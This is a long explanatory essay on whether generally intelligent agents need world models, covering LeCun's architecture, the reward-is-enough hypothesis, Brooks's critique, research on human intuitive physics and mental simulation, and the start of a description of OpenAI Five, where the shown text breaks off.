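# Do generally intelligent agents need a world model, and how far can games stand in for the real world?

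## The claim, its opponents and what "necessary" can mean

A world model is whatever inside an AI system lets it predict what will happen next. Many researchers hold that no machine can be generally intelligent without one. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, they include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and two pioneers of deep learning, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Others reply that a machine can learn good behaviour directly by trial and error, without anyone building a model into it.

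Crossing a busy road is an everyday example of the problem. A pedestrian on the kerb seems to have to predict where a car will be in four seconds, and judge whether its driver has seen her and will slow down. She can't simply try it and see, because a mistake about either could injure her. But thousands of earlier crossings may have left her with a reliable habit that takes her straight from the look of the traffic to walking or waiting, without a forecast. Someone watching from across the street could not tell whether she was predicting or acting out of habit.

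Does an agent that can cope with roads, kitchens, arguments and places it has never seen need to be able to predict how objects and people will behave? If a machine practises in a game or a simulator, where a collision does no damage, how much of what it learns will still work on a real road?

### Agents, policies and models

An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. The pedestrian is one, and so is a chess program, whose observations are positions and whose actions are moves. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. "Wait if any car is within fifty metres" is a policy, though it would fail on a motorway. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes a policy as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action *a* given the task *g* and the history *h* of everything the agent has observed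 and done so far.

Reward is a number that measures progress towards a goal. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. For AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, the reward is 0 until the last move of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss (Silver, Singh and colleagues, *Reward is enough*, 2021).

A model-free learner improves its policy directly from reward. If it stepped out in front of a van and the result was bad, it becomes less likely to step out in similar situations, without having to represent why the result was bad. A model-based learner also learns, or uses, a world model, which is an estimate of p(s′ | s, a), the probability that the world will next be in state *s′* if it is now in state *s* and the agent does *a*. Such a learner could find out how far a van travels in a second by watching traffic, and work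 out that stepping out now would end badly without ever having tried it.

A rollout is a chain of predictions in which each step starts from the result of the one before: a pedestrian steps out, the van brakes, the cyclist behind it swerves, and the pedestrian stops in the middle of the road. A small early error can grow along the chain, and *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists such compounding errors among the field's persistent problems. Engineers also use "rollout" for a sequence of steps that an agent actually plays. Internal simulation means running rollouts in a world model while choosing what to do.

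Transfer is the part of an agent's performance in a new setting that comes from what it learned in an old one. Someone who learned to cross roads in Paris can cross them in Rome at once. In London nearly all of her skill still applies, but her habit of looking left first is dangerous. Silver and colleagues define general intelligence as a flexible ability to achieve a variety of goals in different contexts. As used here, the term also requires transfer to some contexts the agent never met in training, because otherwise a big enough stock of habits would qualify.

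### The case for necessity

Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist, gave the argument for world models its classic form in 1943. In a passage that Quanta Magazine reprints, he wrote that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head can try out alternatives, choose the best and react more safely and competently. He thought that nervous systems and calculating machines shared this ability to model outside events. A model lets a pedestrian imagine a collision instead of suffering one. That makes a model well worth having, but it doesn't show that a general agent needs one.

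In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues argued from human learning that a machine would need two kinds of early knowledge to learn as quickly and flexibly as a person. One is intuitive physics, the expectation that objects persist, fall and block each other's way. The other is intuitive psychology, the expectation that people act on goals and beliefs. The pedestrian uses intuitive physics to predict the car and intuitive psychology to predict its driver.

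*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) reproduces a chart of when infants acquire physical and social concepts. Within about fourteen months they grasp that hidden objects still exist, and then stability, gravity and inertia. They also learn to tell helping from hindering and to see other people's actions as directed at goals. LeCun stresses that they learn much of this by watching, while intervening very little themselves. This is evidence about human general intelligence, and a machine might become generally intelligent in another way.

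LeCun's argument starts from how little practice people need. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, and already knows enough about moving objects to slow down for a bend. A self-driving system that learns by reinforcement might need thousands of trials to discover that taking a bend too fast ends in a skid. LeCun suggests that the difference may lie in world models that people acquire beforehand, largely by observation, and he proposes a machine built around one. In his design, a perception module estimates the present state of the world, an actor proposes actions, a world model predicts their results and a cost module scores the predicted states for "discomfort". A single, configurable world model serves every task, so that the agent can use what it learns in one task in the next.

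The design has two ways of acting. In what LeCun calls Mode-1, perception feeds a policy and the policy puts out an action; the world model plays no part in the choice. Mode-2 goes through a loop:

1. The perception module estimates the current state.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the sequence of states that would follow.
4. The cost module adds up the costs of those states.
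5. The actor revises the sequence to lower the total, and the loop repeats from the third step until the cost stops falling.
6. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, and starts again from what it then observes.

Mode-2 ties up the agent's one world model, so LeCun adds a training step in which a policy learns to reproduce the actions that Mode-2 arrived at. With enough training, the agent performs the skill in Mode-1, without planning, much as an experienced driver changes gear. An agent that reacts without simulating anything at the time may therefore still owe its skill to earlier simulations, and we can't tell this from its behaviour alone.

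LeCun's argument mostly supports a claim about efficiency. People learn from few trials, model-free systems have needed very many, and a world model is a plausible reason for the difference. Someone with unlimited quick, safe trials could accept this and still do without a model. The argument matters more when trials are slow or dangerous, as in driving.

In September 2025, Quanta Magazine reported that LeCun still thought world models were essential and believed that building them would take an entirely new architecture. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were betting that a world model would form by itself inside a network trained on enough video, 3D simulation and other data. Zidan and colleagues count the founding of LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), among the signs of growing investment in world models.

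Part of his 2022 case, the claim that language models were capable only of very limited forms of reasoning, has weakened since. Zhu, writing in October 2026, credits them with broad abilities in reasoning, tool use and interactive problem-solving. Zhu also thinks that predicting the next word of a text may produce an implicit model of the world, meaning predictive information inside a system that nobody designed to hold it.

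### Intelligence as simulation

The boldest version of the claim comes from *Dreams of AIXI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far and weights each program *p* by 2^(−l(p)), where l(p) is the program's length, so short programs count for far more than long ones. It then uses all of these programs together to predict the consequences of every possible action, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

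Each program amounts to a simulation of a possible universe. The post concluded that simulation is the core of intelligence, and that any sufficiently powerful intelligence, whatever its goals, will run simulations that approach the fidelity of real universes.

A commenter disagreed. The commenter granted that people who design chips and software today run simulations, but argued that a much more capable designer would usually find a more efficient way to learn the same thing. As an example, the commenter wrote a few lines of code to add up a list of numbers, without ever running them, and offered ten dollars for any input that would make them fail. Another reader found one, a list that loops back on itself. The commenter conceded the point but argued that it supported their view, since the reader had also found the flaw by thinking about the program, not by running it.

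The post's writer answered that no general method can predict the output of an arbitrary program with less computation than running it, and that an aircraft designer does want to know what the wing will do at 20,000 feet. The commenter accepted the first point but denied that it mattered, because hardly anyone needs to know the complete future behaviour of anything. The owner of a chess program wants to know whether it will follow the rules and win, and a causal model that leaves out nearly everything is often enough to predict that.

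The commenter has the stronger argument about real agents, since they all have limited computing power. AIXI is uncomputable, so it is a weak guide to what such agents must do. Even with unlimited computing power, exhaustive search may not be essential. Theorists have defined a variant of AIXI that relies on learning to predict its own actions, and proved that it converges to AIXI. LeCun's world model is also supposed to leave out detail, predicting in an abstract space that keeps only what the task requires. But the commenter's causal model still makes predictions, so the objection counts against simulating everything in detail but doesn't remove the need for prediction.

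### The opposition

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, rejected the idea on engineering grounds. Early AI programs relied on hand-written models. SHRDLU, in the late 1960s, answered questions about a simulated table of blocks, such as whether a pyramid can support a block, but according to Quanta Magazine such models could not cope with more realistic settings. By the late 1980s Brooks had given up on them. He declared that "the world is its own best model" and that explicit representations only got in the way. On this view, a robot that can look at a room again doesn't need an internal copy of it, which would go out of date as soon as somebody moved a chair. His 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation" became the standard statement of this position.

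Critics have often read Brooks as rejecting every kind of representation, and *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020) quotes his later complaint about this. In the same passages he rejects a narrower idea, that a machine needs an objective inventory of the world, with each thing individually identified and tracked over time in one-to-one correspondence with reality. The pedestrian does not need such an inventory.

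She can keep her eyes on the car and adjust as she goes, but she can't see the result of an action she hasn't taken. She can see where the van is now, but she can't see what happens if she steps out until she does.

Silver and colleagues, then all at DeepMind, oppose the claim in a different way. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise an agent's reward in its environment, and that in a rich enough environment even a trivial reward will require the whole range of abilities. They imagine an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To do very well, it would have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, use vehicles and perhaps found a pebble-collecting company. Maximising reward would also favour predicting other people, because an agent that can anticipate and influence others will usually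 collect more.

This paper is less opposed to world models than its title suggests. Silver and colleagues say their hypothesis makes no assumptions about how the agent works inside, and they list learning a model and planning with it among the ways an agent might maximise reward. Their best example, AlphaZero, looks ahead through possible moves using the rules of the game, a perfect world model that its designers supplied. They deny that a designer must set prediction, or any other ability, as a separate goal. They add that prediction could not be enough by itself, since knowing what will happen does not tell an agent what to do.

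LeCun replies directly to Silver and colleagues, and they disagree about where the learning comes from. He argues that one number per step carries very little information, so an agent that learns from reward alone needs an enormous number of trials. If the agent also learns by predicting its observations, prediction sets most of its parameters and reward plays a minor role. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how many trials their agents would need. They conjecture that powerful agents in complex environments will develop intelligence in practice, and they admit that their examples, mostly games, are far narrower than the world an animal faces.

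So the two camps could agree that a finished general agent would contain a world model, but still disagree about whether its designers have to build it in.

### One term, several things

Part of the confusion comes from the different uses of the term "world model". Zhu finds it applied to systems that predict the effects of actions, to video generators, to learned simulators and to networks that predict observations and actions together, and notes that even a policy can be regarded as implicitly containing a model. Zidan and colleagues distinguish two senses. The narrow one, from reinforcement learning, is a learned function that gives the next state and the reward. The broad one covers any general-purpose simulator that can support reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.

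World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from a company that builds such systems, sorts them by output:

| Kind | What it puts out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer | Images for human eyes | A video generator that turns a text prompt into a drone shot |
| Simulator | The state of the world: geometry, physics, motion | A physics engine in which a robot controller trains |
| Planner | Actions | A system that decides what a robot should do next |

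A renderer can produce a city that looks flawless from above but stops making sense when someone tries to drive through it, so good pictures are weak evidence of a good world model.

Here a world model is anything in an agent that lets it predict what will happen next, given the present state and an action. The prediction must take the action into account, so a system that continues a video of traffic but can't predict what would happen if the pedestrian stepped out is not a world model. A planner is not a world model just because it produces good actions, though it may contain one. The definition covers both explicit models, which are separate parts built to predict, and implicit ones.

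### Three claims under one word

"A general agent needs a world model" can mean any of the following, and people who argue about it often mean different things by it.

1. Its policy must contain information about how the world works.
2. It must have a separate part that does the predicting.
3. It must run simulations when it decides.

The claim about information is the easiest to defend, but also the easiest to make trivial. Even the rule "wait if any car is within fifty metres" reflects something about cars, and any policy that works on roads will reflect something about roads. The claim has content only if it means that somebody could recover predictions from the agent, including predictions about actions it would not choose. A formal proof shows that this is possible for one class of agents. Brooks's better arguments don't refute the claim, and Silver and colleagues more or less expect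 it to be true.

The claim about a separate part is what Brooks denied and what LeCun's design embodies. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2 with no explicit model of the game, counts against it as far as one game can. Zhu also gives a reason to think the line between the parts is partly a matter of engineering. Suppose that one network learns the joint probability of the next action *a* and the next observation *o′*, given the history *h*. By the ordinary rules of probability,

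p(a, o′ | h) = p(a | h) × p(o′ | h, a).

The first factor is a policy and the second is a world model. A single network can supply both, depending on what the user gives it and what they ask it to fill in, which makes it hard to say whether the predictive part is separate.

The most demanding claim is that an agent must simulate at the moment of decision. *Dreams of AIXI* takes an extreme form of this position. LeCun holds a milder one, in which an agent simulates when the situation is new and reacts when it is familiar. But an agent can also use a learned model only in training, to generate practice that improves its policy, and then act without simulating. Such an agent would refute the claim about simulation, even though its abilities came from training with a world model.

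### What a game can be used for

Games come into the dispute in three roles, and success in one of them says little about the others.

A game used for training supplies experience that would be too slow, costly or dangerous to collect in reality. World Labs describes simulators for robot controllers and autonomous vehicles this way. The training succeeds if the system then performs well on a real road or with a real object in its hand.

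A game used as a test shows what a system can do, whatever the system trained on. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, defended this use when Brooks was urging researchers to work with physical robots. Its abstract argues that software environments need relatively little money, effort and expertise, and that they allow systematic experiments. A win is evidence of general ability only to the extent that the game differs from what the system practised. AlphaZero practised Go itself, so its results in Go show how well a system can learn that game from reward.

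Games can record what was on the screen, what the player did and what came next. Ordinary video doesn't record actions, so a system trained on it can learn how scenes usually unfold but has a harder time learning what its own actions would change. LeCun notes that the quality of a world model will depend greatly on the diversity of the sequences it trains on. A system may therefore learn less about roads from a million hours of one racing game than from a much smaller collection of many different games, even if the racing game looks more like a road.

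## Human reasoning: do people predict by simulating?

Humans are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts, so it makes sense to ask whether they predict by simulating. Evidence about people can count against the claim that simulation is necessary more easily than for it. If people handle some new situation without simulating it, simulation isn't necessary there, but even if they always simulate, a machine might work differently.

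Most of the evidence comes from simple physical scenes, because experimenters can calculate what would really happen and compare it with what people expect.

### The game engine in the head

The leading theory brings Craik's small-scale model up to date with software from video games. A game's physics engine is the program that works out how crates tumble and balls bounce, one small time step after another, fast enough to keep up with the player. Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2017), in *Mind Games*, propose that the mind contains something similar. On their account, someone who wonders whether a stack of plates will topple does the following:

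1. She rebuilds the scene in her mind as a rough set of objects with positions, weights and friction, and she is a little unsure about each.
2. She runs the scene forward for a second or two, using approximate laws of motion.
3. She repeats the run a few times, with the plates in slightly different positions or with a small random push.
4. She bases her judgement on how the runs ended. If the real plates then do something else, she revises her beliefs about them.

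Suppose she makes five runs and the stack falls in four of them. She judges that it has about an 80% chance of falling. The 80% expresses her uncertainty about exactly where the plates are and what might knock them, not randomness in the real stack. If the stack would fall in 80% of a very large number of runs, an estimate from only five will typically be off by about 18 percentage points, which is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5). That is accurate enough for deciding whether to move the plates.

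Game engines use crude shortcuts to save computation, and Ullman and colleagues look for the same shortcuts in people. An engine often checks for collisions using a simple box drawn around an object instead of its actual shape. Infants younger than about twelve and a half months expect an L-shaped block to stay up on a support that is too small for it, as an engine would predict if it replaced the L with its box. The match is suggestive, but psychologists knew about the infants' mistake before the comparison was made. Ullman and colleagues treat the extent to which people simulate as an open question.

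### The block towers

The best-known test is in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013). Thirteen people saw 60 towers of ten randomly stacked blocks, six times each, and rated from 1 to 7 whether each tower would fall. The researchers then ran the same towers through an ordinary physics engine with some noise added. They shifted the blocks at random by about a fifth of a block's shorter side, to represent imperfect eyesight, and applied forces about as strong as a light tap. The model's answer was the average proportion of blocks that fell across the runs.

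That answer had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. The same engine without noise, which computes what each tower really does, reached only 0.64. People were right about only 66% of the towers, and the noisy model made many of the same mistakes. One delicately balanced tower would have stood, but people rated it among the least stable. In the noisy model it nearly always fell, because almost any small shift brings it down.

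In four more tasks, people pointed to where a tower would land, allowed for some blocks being ten times heavier than others, and guessed whether more red or yellow blocks would drop off a table if something bumped it. For each task, the researchers compared the full model with a version that lacked one relevant piece of information.

| Task | Full model's correlation with people | Reduced model | What the reduced model lacked |
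|---|---|---|---|
| Will it fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 | Noise |
| In which direction? | 0.80 | 0.61 | Noise |
| Will it fall? (heavy and light blocks) | 0.80 | 0.63 | The difference in weight |
| In which direction? (heavy and light blocks) | 0.78 | 0.41 | The difference in weight |
| Which colour falls off? (bump from any side) | 0.89 | 0.68 | Obstacles on the table |
| Which colour falls off? (bump from a known side) | 0.86 | 0.64 | Obstacles on the table |

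Battaglia and colleagues found that simulation predicted people's answers better in every task than an account based on learned visual features, such as a tower's height and the position of its blocks, even though they had to tailor the features to each task. Judging towers by such features would be the human counterpart of a model-free policy. Practice didn't improve people's ratings, and ten new people who never found out whether they were right gave almost the same ratings, so people didn't learn their method during the experiment. From how much each person's answers varied, Battaglia and colleagues estimated that a judgement rested on roughly three to seven simulations.

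These results are strong evidence for a theory of *what* people predict but weaker evidence of *how* they do it, because a person could reach the same answers in another way. Davis and Marcus (2015) make this objection in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models* and point to older experiments that also measured how long people took to answer. In one, people had to say whether marks on two interlocking gears would meet when the gears turned. Those who pictured the gears turning took longer the further the gears had to turn, while those who compared distances along the rims took about the same time whatever the angle. Only the first group was simulating, though both methods give the right answer.

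### Problems that people solve without simulating

Davis and Marcus argue that simulation explains at most a small part of human physical reasoning. *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021) expands the argument with everyday cases. Suppose an eel is swimming in a closed tank, and you want to know whether it will still be there in a minute. To find out by simulation, you would need to know how eels swim, then simulate a great many possible swims and check that each one ends inside the tank. In another case, an airline loses a locked suitcase with a shirt in it, and three days later the suitcase turns up in Dallas, battered but still locked. Nobody knows what happened to it on the way, so there is nothing to simulate, yet the shirt is certainly inside. The rule that things in a closed container stay there settles both cases.

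People do seem to use such rules. In an experiment by Kevin Smith and colleagues (2013), people watched a ball bounce around a table and guessed which of two targets it would reach first. A noisy simulation matched most of their guesses. But when the layout forced the ball to reach one target first whatever path it took, people gave the right answer much earlier than the simulation could.

The other half of the case is about people's mistakes. When people draw the path of a pendulum's weight after someone cuts the string, they do very badly and sometimes get even the general shape wrong. But they do well when asked to place a bucket to catch the same weight. A single mental simulator with the right physics should do well at both tasks. Davis and colleagues conclude that people use different methods for different tasks. They object that the theory makes no general, testable prediction until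 someone can say which problems people solve by simulation.

Defenders of the simulation account had already conceded some limits. Ullman and colleagues accept that people solve some problems by quick qualitative reasoning and have trouble simulating spinning objects. Battaglia and colleagues found signs that people use rules of thumb when a simulation would take too long. Both sides therefore accept that people combine simulation with other methods, but they disagree about how much people rely on each. The critics' examples are decisive only against the theory that people always simulate.

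Evidence that people predict without simulating doesn't count against world models in general. Someone who knows that things in a closed container stay there can predict, without simulating anything, that a box's contents will stay inside if she shakes it, posts it or drops it down the stairs.

### A judgement that no consistent simulation would produce

Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020), in *Broken Physics*, looked for an error that simulation could not make. They showed 60 people short clips of a pink sphere dropping towards a hole in the grass while a cannonball flew towards the sphere. Each clip stopped before the two could meet. Each person saw a scene twice, with unrelated clips in between. One time they rated how likely the sphere was to end up on the grass, and the other time they rated how likely it was that the cannonball would hit the sphere *and* the sphere would end up on the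 grass.

"Hit, then grass" can't be more likely than "grass", because every case of "hit, then grass" is also a case of "grass". But people gave "hit, then grass" an average of 44.69% and plain "grass" only 37.40%. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy and had already found it in many judgements about people and politics. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that people predict by running a mental game engine, because in any set of simulated runs, those that end on the grass after a hit can't outnumber all those that end on the grass. The effect persisted in a larger experiment with 180 people, which tested whether the wording had misled participants.

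In *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics*, Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2021) set out three requirements for any simulation theory: a simulation must track the objects in the scene, move time forward for all of them together, and yield probabilities that obey the rules of probability. In their experiments, people violated all three. For example, people often failed to notice when one or two objects out of ten appeared or vanished.

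Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, answered that people simulate only the part of a scene that seems to matter. A question about the sphere alone doesn't mention the cannonball, so people sometimes leave the cannonball out. Write *H* for a hit, *G* for ending on the grass and *p(S)* for the probability that someone includes the cannonball. The judgement about the grass is then

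p(G) = p(S) × [p(H) p(G | H) + (1 − p(H)) p(G | not H)] + (1 − p(S)) × p(G | not H).

Suppose a sphere is right above the hole, with an 80% chance of a hit, a 90% chance of grass after a hit and a 10% chance of grass without one. The probability of "hit, then grass" is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. Someone who always includes the cannonball gives "grass" a probability of 74%, which is consistent because it is higher than 72%. If people include the cannonball only 87% of the time, their average estimate for "grass" drops to about 66%, which is below 72%, so the fallacy appears.

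The 87% figure best fitted the answers of 60 people to 15 scenes. The theory also predicts that the fallacy should fade in some scenes, for instance when the sphere starts above the grass on the cannonball's side. Its predictions matched people's answers well across the scenes (a correlation of 0.91). People again committed the fallacy in scenes like those of the original study, but not over all 15 scenes together.

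This counters the claim that simulation could not produce the error, but the fit is weaker evidence for simulation than it seems. Bass and colleagues calculated the predictions from people's ratings of how likely a hit was, and how likely grass was with and without a hit. The equation would fit equally well if people had reached those ratings by rules of thumb and sometimes forgot the cannonball. The fit also covers only one kind of scene, while Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found the fallacy with block towers and bouncing balls too.

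### Simulating only what comes up

If people simulate only the objects that matter, it is unclear how they know which ones matter before running the simulation. Working this out exactly would mean simulating the whole scene, which partial simulation is meant to avoid.

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, suggest that people add objects to a mental simulation as they run it, rather than choosing them all in advance. To predict where a ball will go, people might start with only the ball and the floor. They simulate the ball's motion a little way, look at the part of the scene it is heading for, add any object in its way and continue, gradually forgetting objects that no longer matter. The researchers tested this against data from an earlier experiment in which people planned a route through a maze whose walls stayed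 hidden until they moved the mouse over them. In two versions of the task, the just-in-time model predicted which walls people would uncover with correlations of 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for a rival model that chooses the most useful set of walls for planning. The two models were almost equally good at predicting which walls people remembered.

Rodney Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model is half right about human prediction. People look up most of the detail in a scene when they need it instead of remembering it, but they use that detail to simulate what will happen next. Chen and colleagues tested only scenes that stay in view and in which objects affect one another only when close. Looking things up doesn't work when something relevant is hidden, as when a pedestrian has to allow for a cyclist behind a van.

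Other recent work also finds that people simplify a great deal. In *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026), people were worse at noticing a change inside an object's hollow than a matching change on a part that sticks out, as if the mind filled in hollows the way a game engine does. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) combines simulation with mental shortcuts, because simulation alone doesn't fully explain what people do in demanding or unfamiliar conditions.

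### Games that nobody has played

People judging blocks can draw on a lifetime of handling objects. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested judgements for which people had much less experience to draw on. The study used 121 invented board games, variations on noughts and crosses with different boards and rules. Its 238 participants saw only the rules and an empty board, and estimated how likely the first player was to win and how likely a draw was.

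The researchers' model of a beginner simulates about six complete games, playing both sides, and counts the results. At each turn it looks one move ahead, scores every square by how far it advances the player's own line or blocks the opponent's, and picks a square at random, favoring high scores. The model accounted for 81% of the variation in people's estimates. Because people's estimates differ from one another, even a perfect model could account for only about 82%. An expert-like model that looked about five moves ahead accounted for 65%, and random play for 47%.

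In another experiment, 302 people actually played the games, each playing any given game only once. The beginner model described their moves better than the expert-like and random models in 37 of 41 games. It did poorly on some unusual games, such as those where completing a line loses.

This is the best human evidence for simulation in a new situation. Nobody had won or lost any of these games before, so nobody could have learned a policy for them from reward. The rules specified what each move would do, so people had a world model without having to learn one, and they seem to have got useful answers by running it a few times. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the games were new but of a familiar type, so some of people's skill may have come from habits they learned in noughts and crosses. Simulating a game also required a policy for choosing the imagined players' moves, and a very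 simple one was enough.

### Predicting other people

A pedestrian mostly needs to predict what drivers will do. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how people do this. According to theory-theory, people learn principles about minds much as they learn principles about objects. For example, people act on their beliefs to get what they want, and someone who can't see a thing usually doesn't know about it. According to simulation theory, people use their own minds as the model. The pedestrian imagines being in the driver's seat, decides what to do, and expects the driver to do the same.

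Both theories can explain the best-known finding in the field. A child watches a character put chocolate in one cupboard and leave the room. Someone then moves the chocolate to a second cupboard. When asked where the character will look for it, most children under about four point to the second cupboard. Theory-theorists conclude that these children don't yet have the idea of a false belief, while simulation theorists conclude that they can't yet set aside what they know themselves.

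The theories differ more sharply about surprising behaviour. The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols pointed out that people often fail to foresee the results of psychology experiments, such as shoppers' tendency to prefer the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings. If people predicted others by running their own decision-making, they should foresee these results, because their own minds have the same bias. A simulation theorist can reply that imagining a row of stockings doesn't trigger the bias the way seeing one does. This reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test.

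Inverse planning gives the problem a mathematical form. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed it in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). Planning goes from a goal to actions, and inverse planning goes from actions back to the goal, by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal).

Suppose three in ten drivers at this crossing mean to stop for pedestrians. A driver who means to stop would slow down at this point 80% of the time, and one who means to drive on would do so 20% of the time, perhaps because of a bend. If a car slows down, the probability that its driver means to stop is (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%. The pedestrian can then predict what the car will do next by working out how a driver with that goal would act.

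The rule is consistent with both theories, since the figures for how a driver would act could come from general principles or from imagining oneself at the wheel. The figures also draw on physical knowledge. A talk in the Vision Sciences Society's symposium *Intuitive physical reasoning in brains, minds, and machines* reviewed evidence that people use what they know about bodies as physical objects to judge what others want and how hard they are trying.

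Collins and colleagues asked another 314 people to predict the moves of strangers in recorded games. The model that best described how beginners play also best described how people expect other beginners to play. Simulation theory predicts this result, but someone with an accurate theory of how beginners think would give the same answers. If simulation theory is right, people predict what others will do by applying their own policy to the other person's situation, and have no separate model of other minds.

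### Learning from imagined experience

People may also learn by simulating, a possibility that the philosopher Sara Aronowitz and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo discuss in *Learning through Simulation*. One of their examples is a puzzle about two glasses of the same height, one wide and one narrow, filled with water to the same level. The puzzle is which glass spills first if you tip them together. People often answer wrongly, but many correctly choose the wide one when they close their eyes and imagine tipping the glasses in their hands.

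A person could also find out which glass has to tip further by observing real glasses being tipped, or by drawing them and inferring the answer. If the wide glass is as wide as it is tall and half full, the water reaches the rim at 45 degrees, and a narrower glass has to tip further. Aronowitz and Lombrozo argue that imagining the tipping is neither observation nor inference. Unlike someone who infers the answer, a person who imagines the tipping may not know why the answer is right. She also learns what her own model predicts, which may differ from what an observer would see.

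A golfer whose imagined shots land further left than her real ones can't discover the error by imagining more shots. She has to hit some balls and compare where they land with what she imagined. Once she has found the error, she can correct her model and practise in imagination. Later she may swing without imagining anything, as in LeCun's Mode-1.

### Reasoning without mental images

Some people say they have no mental images. Asked to picture a friend's face, they know what it looks like but see nothing. The neurologist Adam Zeman and colleagues named this condition aphantasia in 2015. The difference seems to go beyond how people describe their imagery. When most people imagine one of two patterns and are then shown both at once, one to each eye, they tend to see the one they imagined. Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson found in 2018 that imagining a pattern had almost no effect on what people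 with aphantasia saw.

People with aphantasia, who form few or no mental images, still hold demanding jobs, find their way around and generally do well on reasoning tests. Ed Catmull, a co-founder of the animation company Pixar, has aphantasia. Vivid mental imagery is therefore not necessary for general intelligence, which weakens the argument that machines need a world model because people "see" the future in their heads.

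But people with aphantasia may still predict unconsciously. The game-engine theory doesn't require pictures. As Davis and colleagues note, its models often produce a judgement without conscious visualisation, and they run forward a list of objects with positions and weights. *Chain of Time* (2025), which applies the idea of mental simulation to image-generating AI, draws a comparison with computer graphics, where a program can answer questions about a scene without drawing it. In World Labs' terms, a person with aphantasia may have a simulator but no renderer. Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues found in 2021 that people with aphantasia who drew a room from memory included fewer objects than others did, but placed them just as accurately. A mental physics engine would need that kind of spatial information.

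### Which sense of "necessary" the evidence supports

The human evidence most strongly supports the claim about information. People can say what would happen if they bumped the table, shook the box or made a move in a game they have never played, even if they don't intend to do so. They can do this whether they use a noisy simulation or a rule about closed containers, and people without mental imagery can do it too.

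Evidence that the mind has a separate part for making predictions is weaker. *When it all falls down* reports that physical prediction is not just general spatial ability or working memory, and *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* argues that the mind has a resource specifically for it. That resource could run simulations, but it could also apply a set of general rules. According to simulation theory, people could predict each other's behavior without a separate part.

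The claim that an agent must simulate whenever it decides fits people poorly. They skip simulation when a rule is enough, and otherwise they seem to run only a few short simulations that leave out most of the scene. The weaker claim that an agent must be *able* to simulate when it meets something new fits much better, and the best support for it comes from the unplayed games. Nobody has found a group of people who handle new situations without that ability, so human evidence can't show whether a general agent could lack it.

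## OpenAI Five: beating the Dota 2 world champions without an explicit world model

Designers can build a machine without an explicit world model, so machines can provide evidence that people can't. The best-known example is OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained in 2018 and 2019 to play the video game Dota 2. It beat the world champions without a component built to predict the game's next state, and without looking ahead before making a move.

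### The game

In Dota 2, two teams of five play on a square map with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls a "hero", a character with its own abilities. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called "creeps" march along the lanes, and towers defend each side. Heroes gather gold, buy items that make them stronger, and fight. The game ends when one team destroys the Ancient, the main building in the other team's base.

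A team can see only what is near its own units and buildings. Fog hides the rest of the map, so a good player has to work out where the missing opponents have gone and what they are planning.

A Dota 2 game lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames a second (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times per game, compared with roughly 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. Each time, it received about 16,000 numbers and chose from 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero. AlphaZero's method of looking ahead would be awkward in Dota 2 because the rules fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code and take milliseconds per frame to apply, while a chess engine needs nanoseconds. A program also can't simulate a game exactly from a partly hidden position.

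### Choosing a move

Each of Five's heroes was controlled by its own copy of the same neural network, which had about 159 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The copies differed only in an input that identified the hero. Most of the network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that keeps a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates it with each new observation. The hidden state was almost the only way an event from a minute earlier could affect the current move.

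Every 0.13 seconds, each copy went through the same steps:

1. The game's programming interface supplied the current observation as a list of numbers.
2. The network combined the observation with its hidden state and updated the hidden state.
3. From the new hidden state, it computed a probability for each possible action and, separately, an estimate of how much reward would follow. Engineers call this estimate the value.
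4. The program drew an action at random according to the probabilities, and the game moved on.

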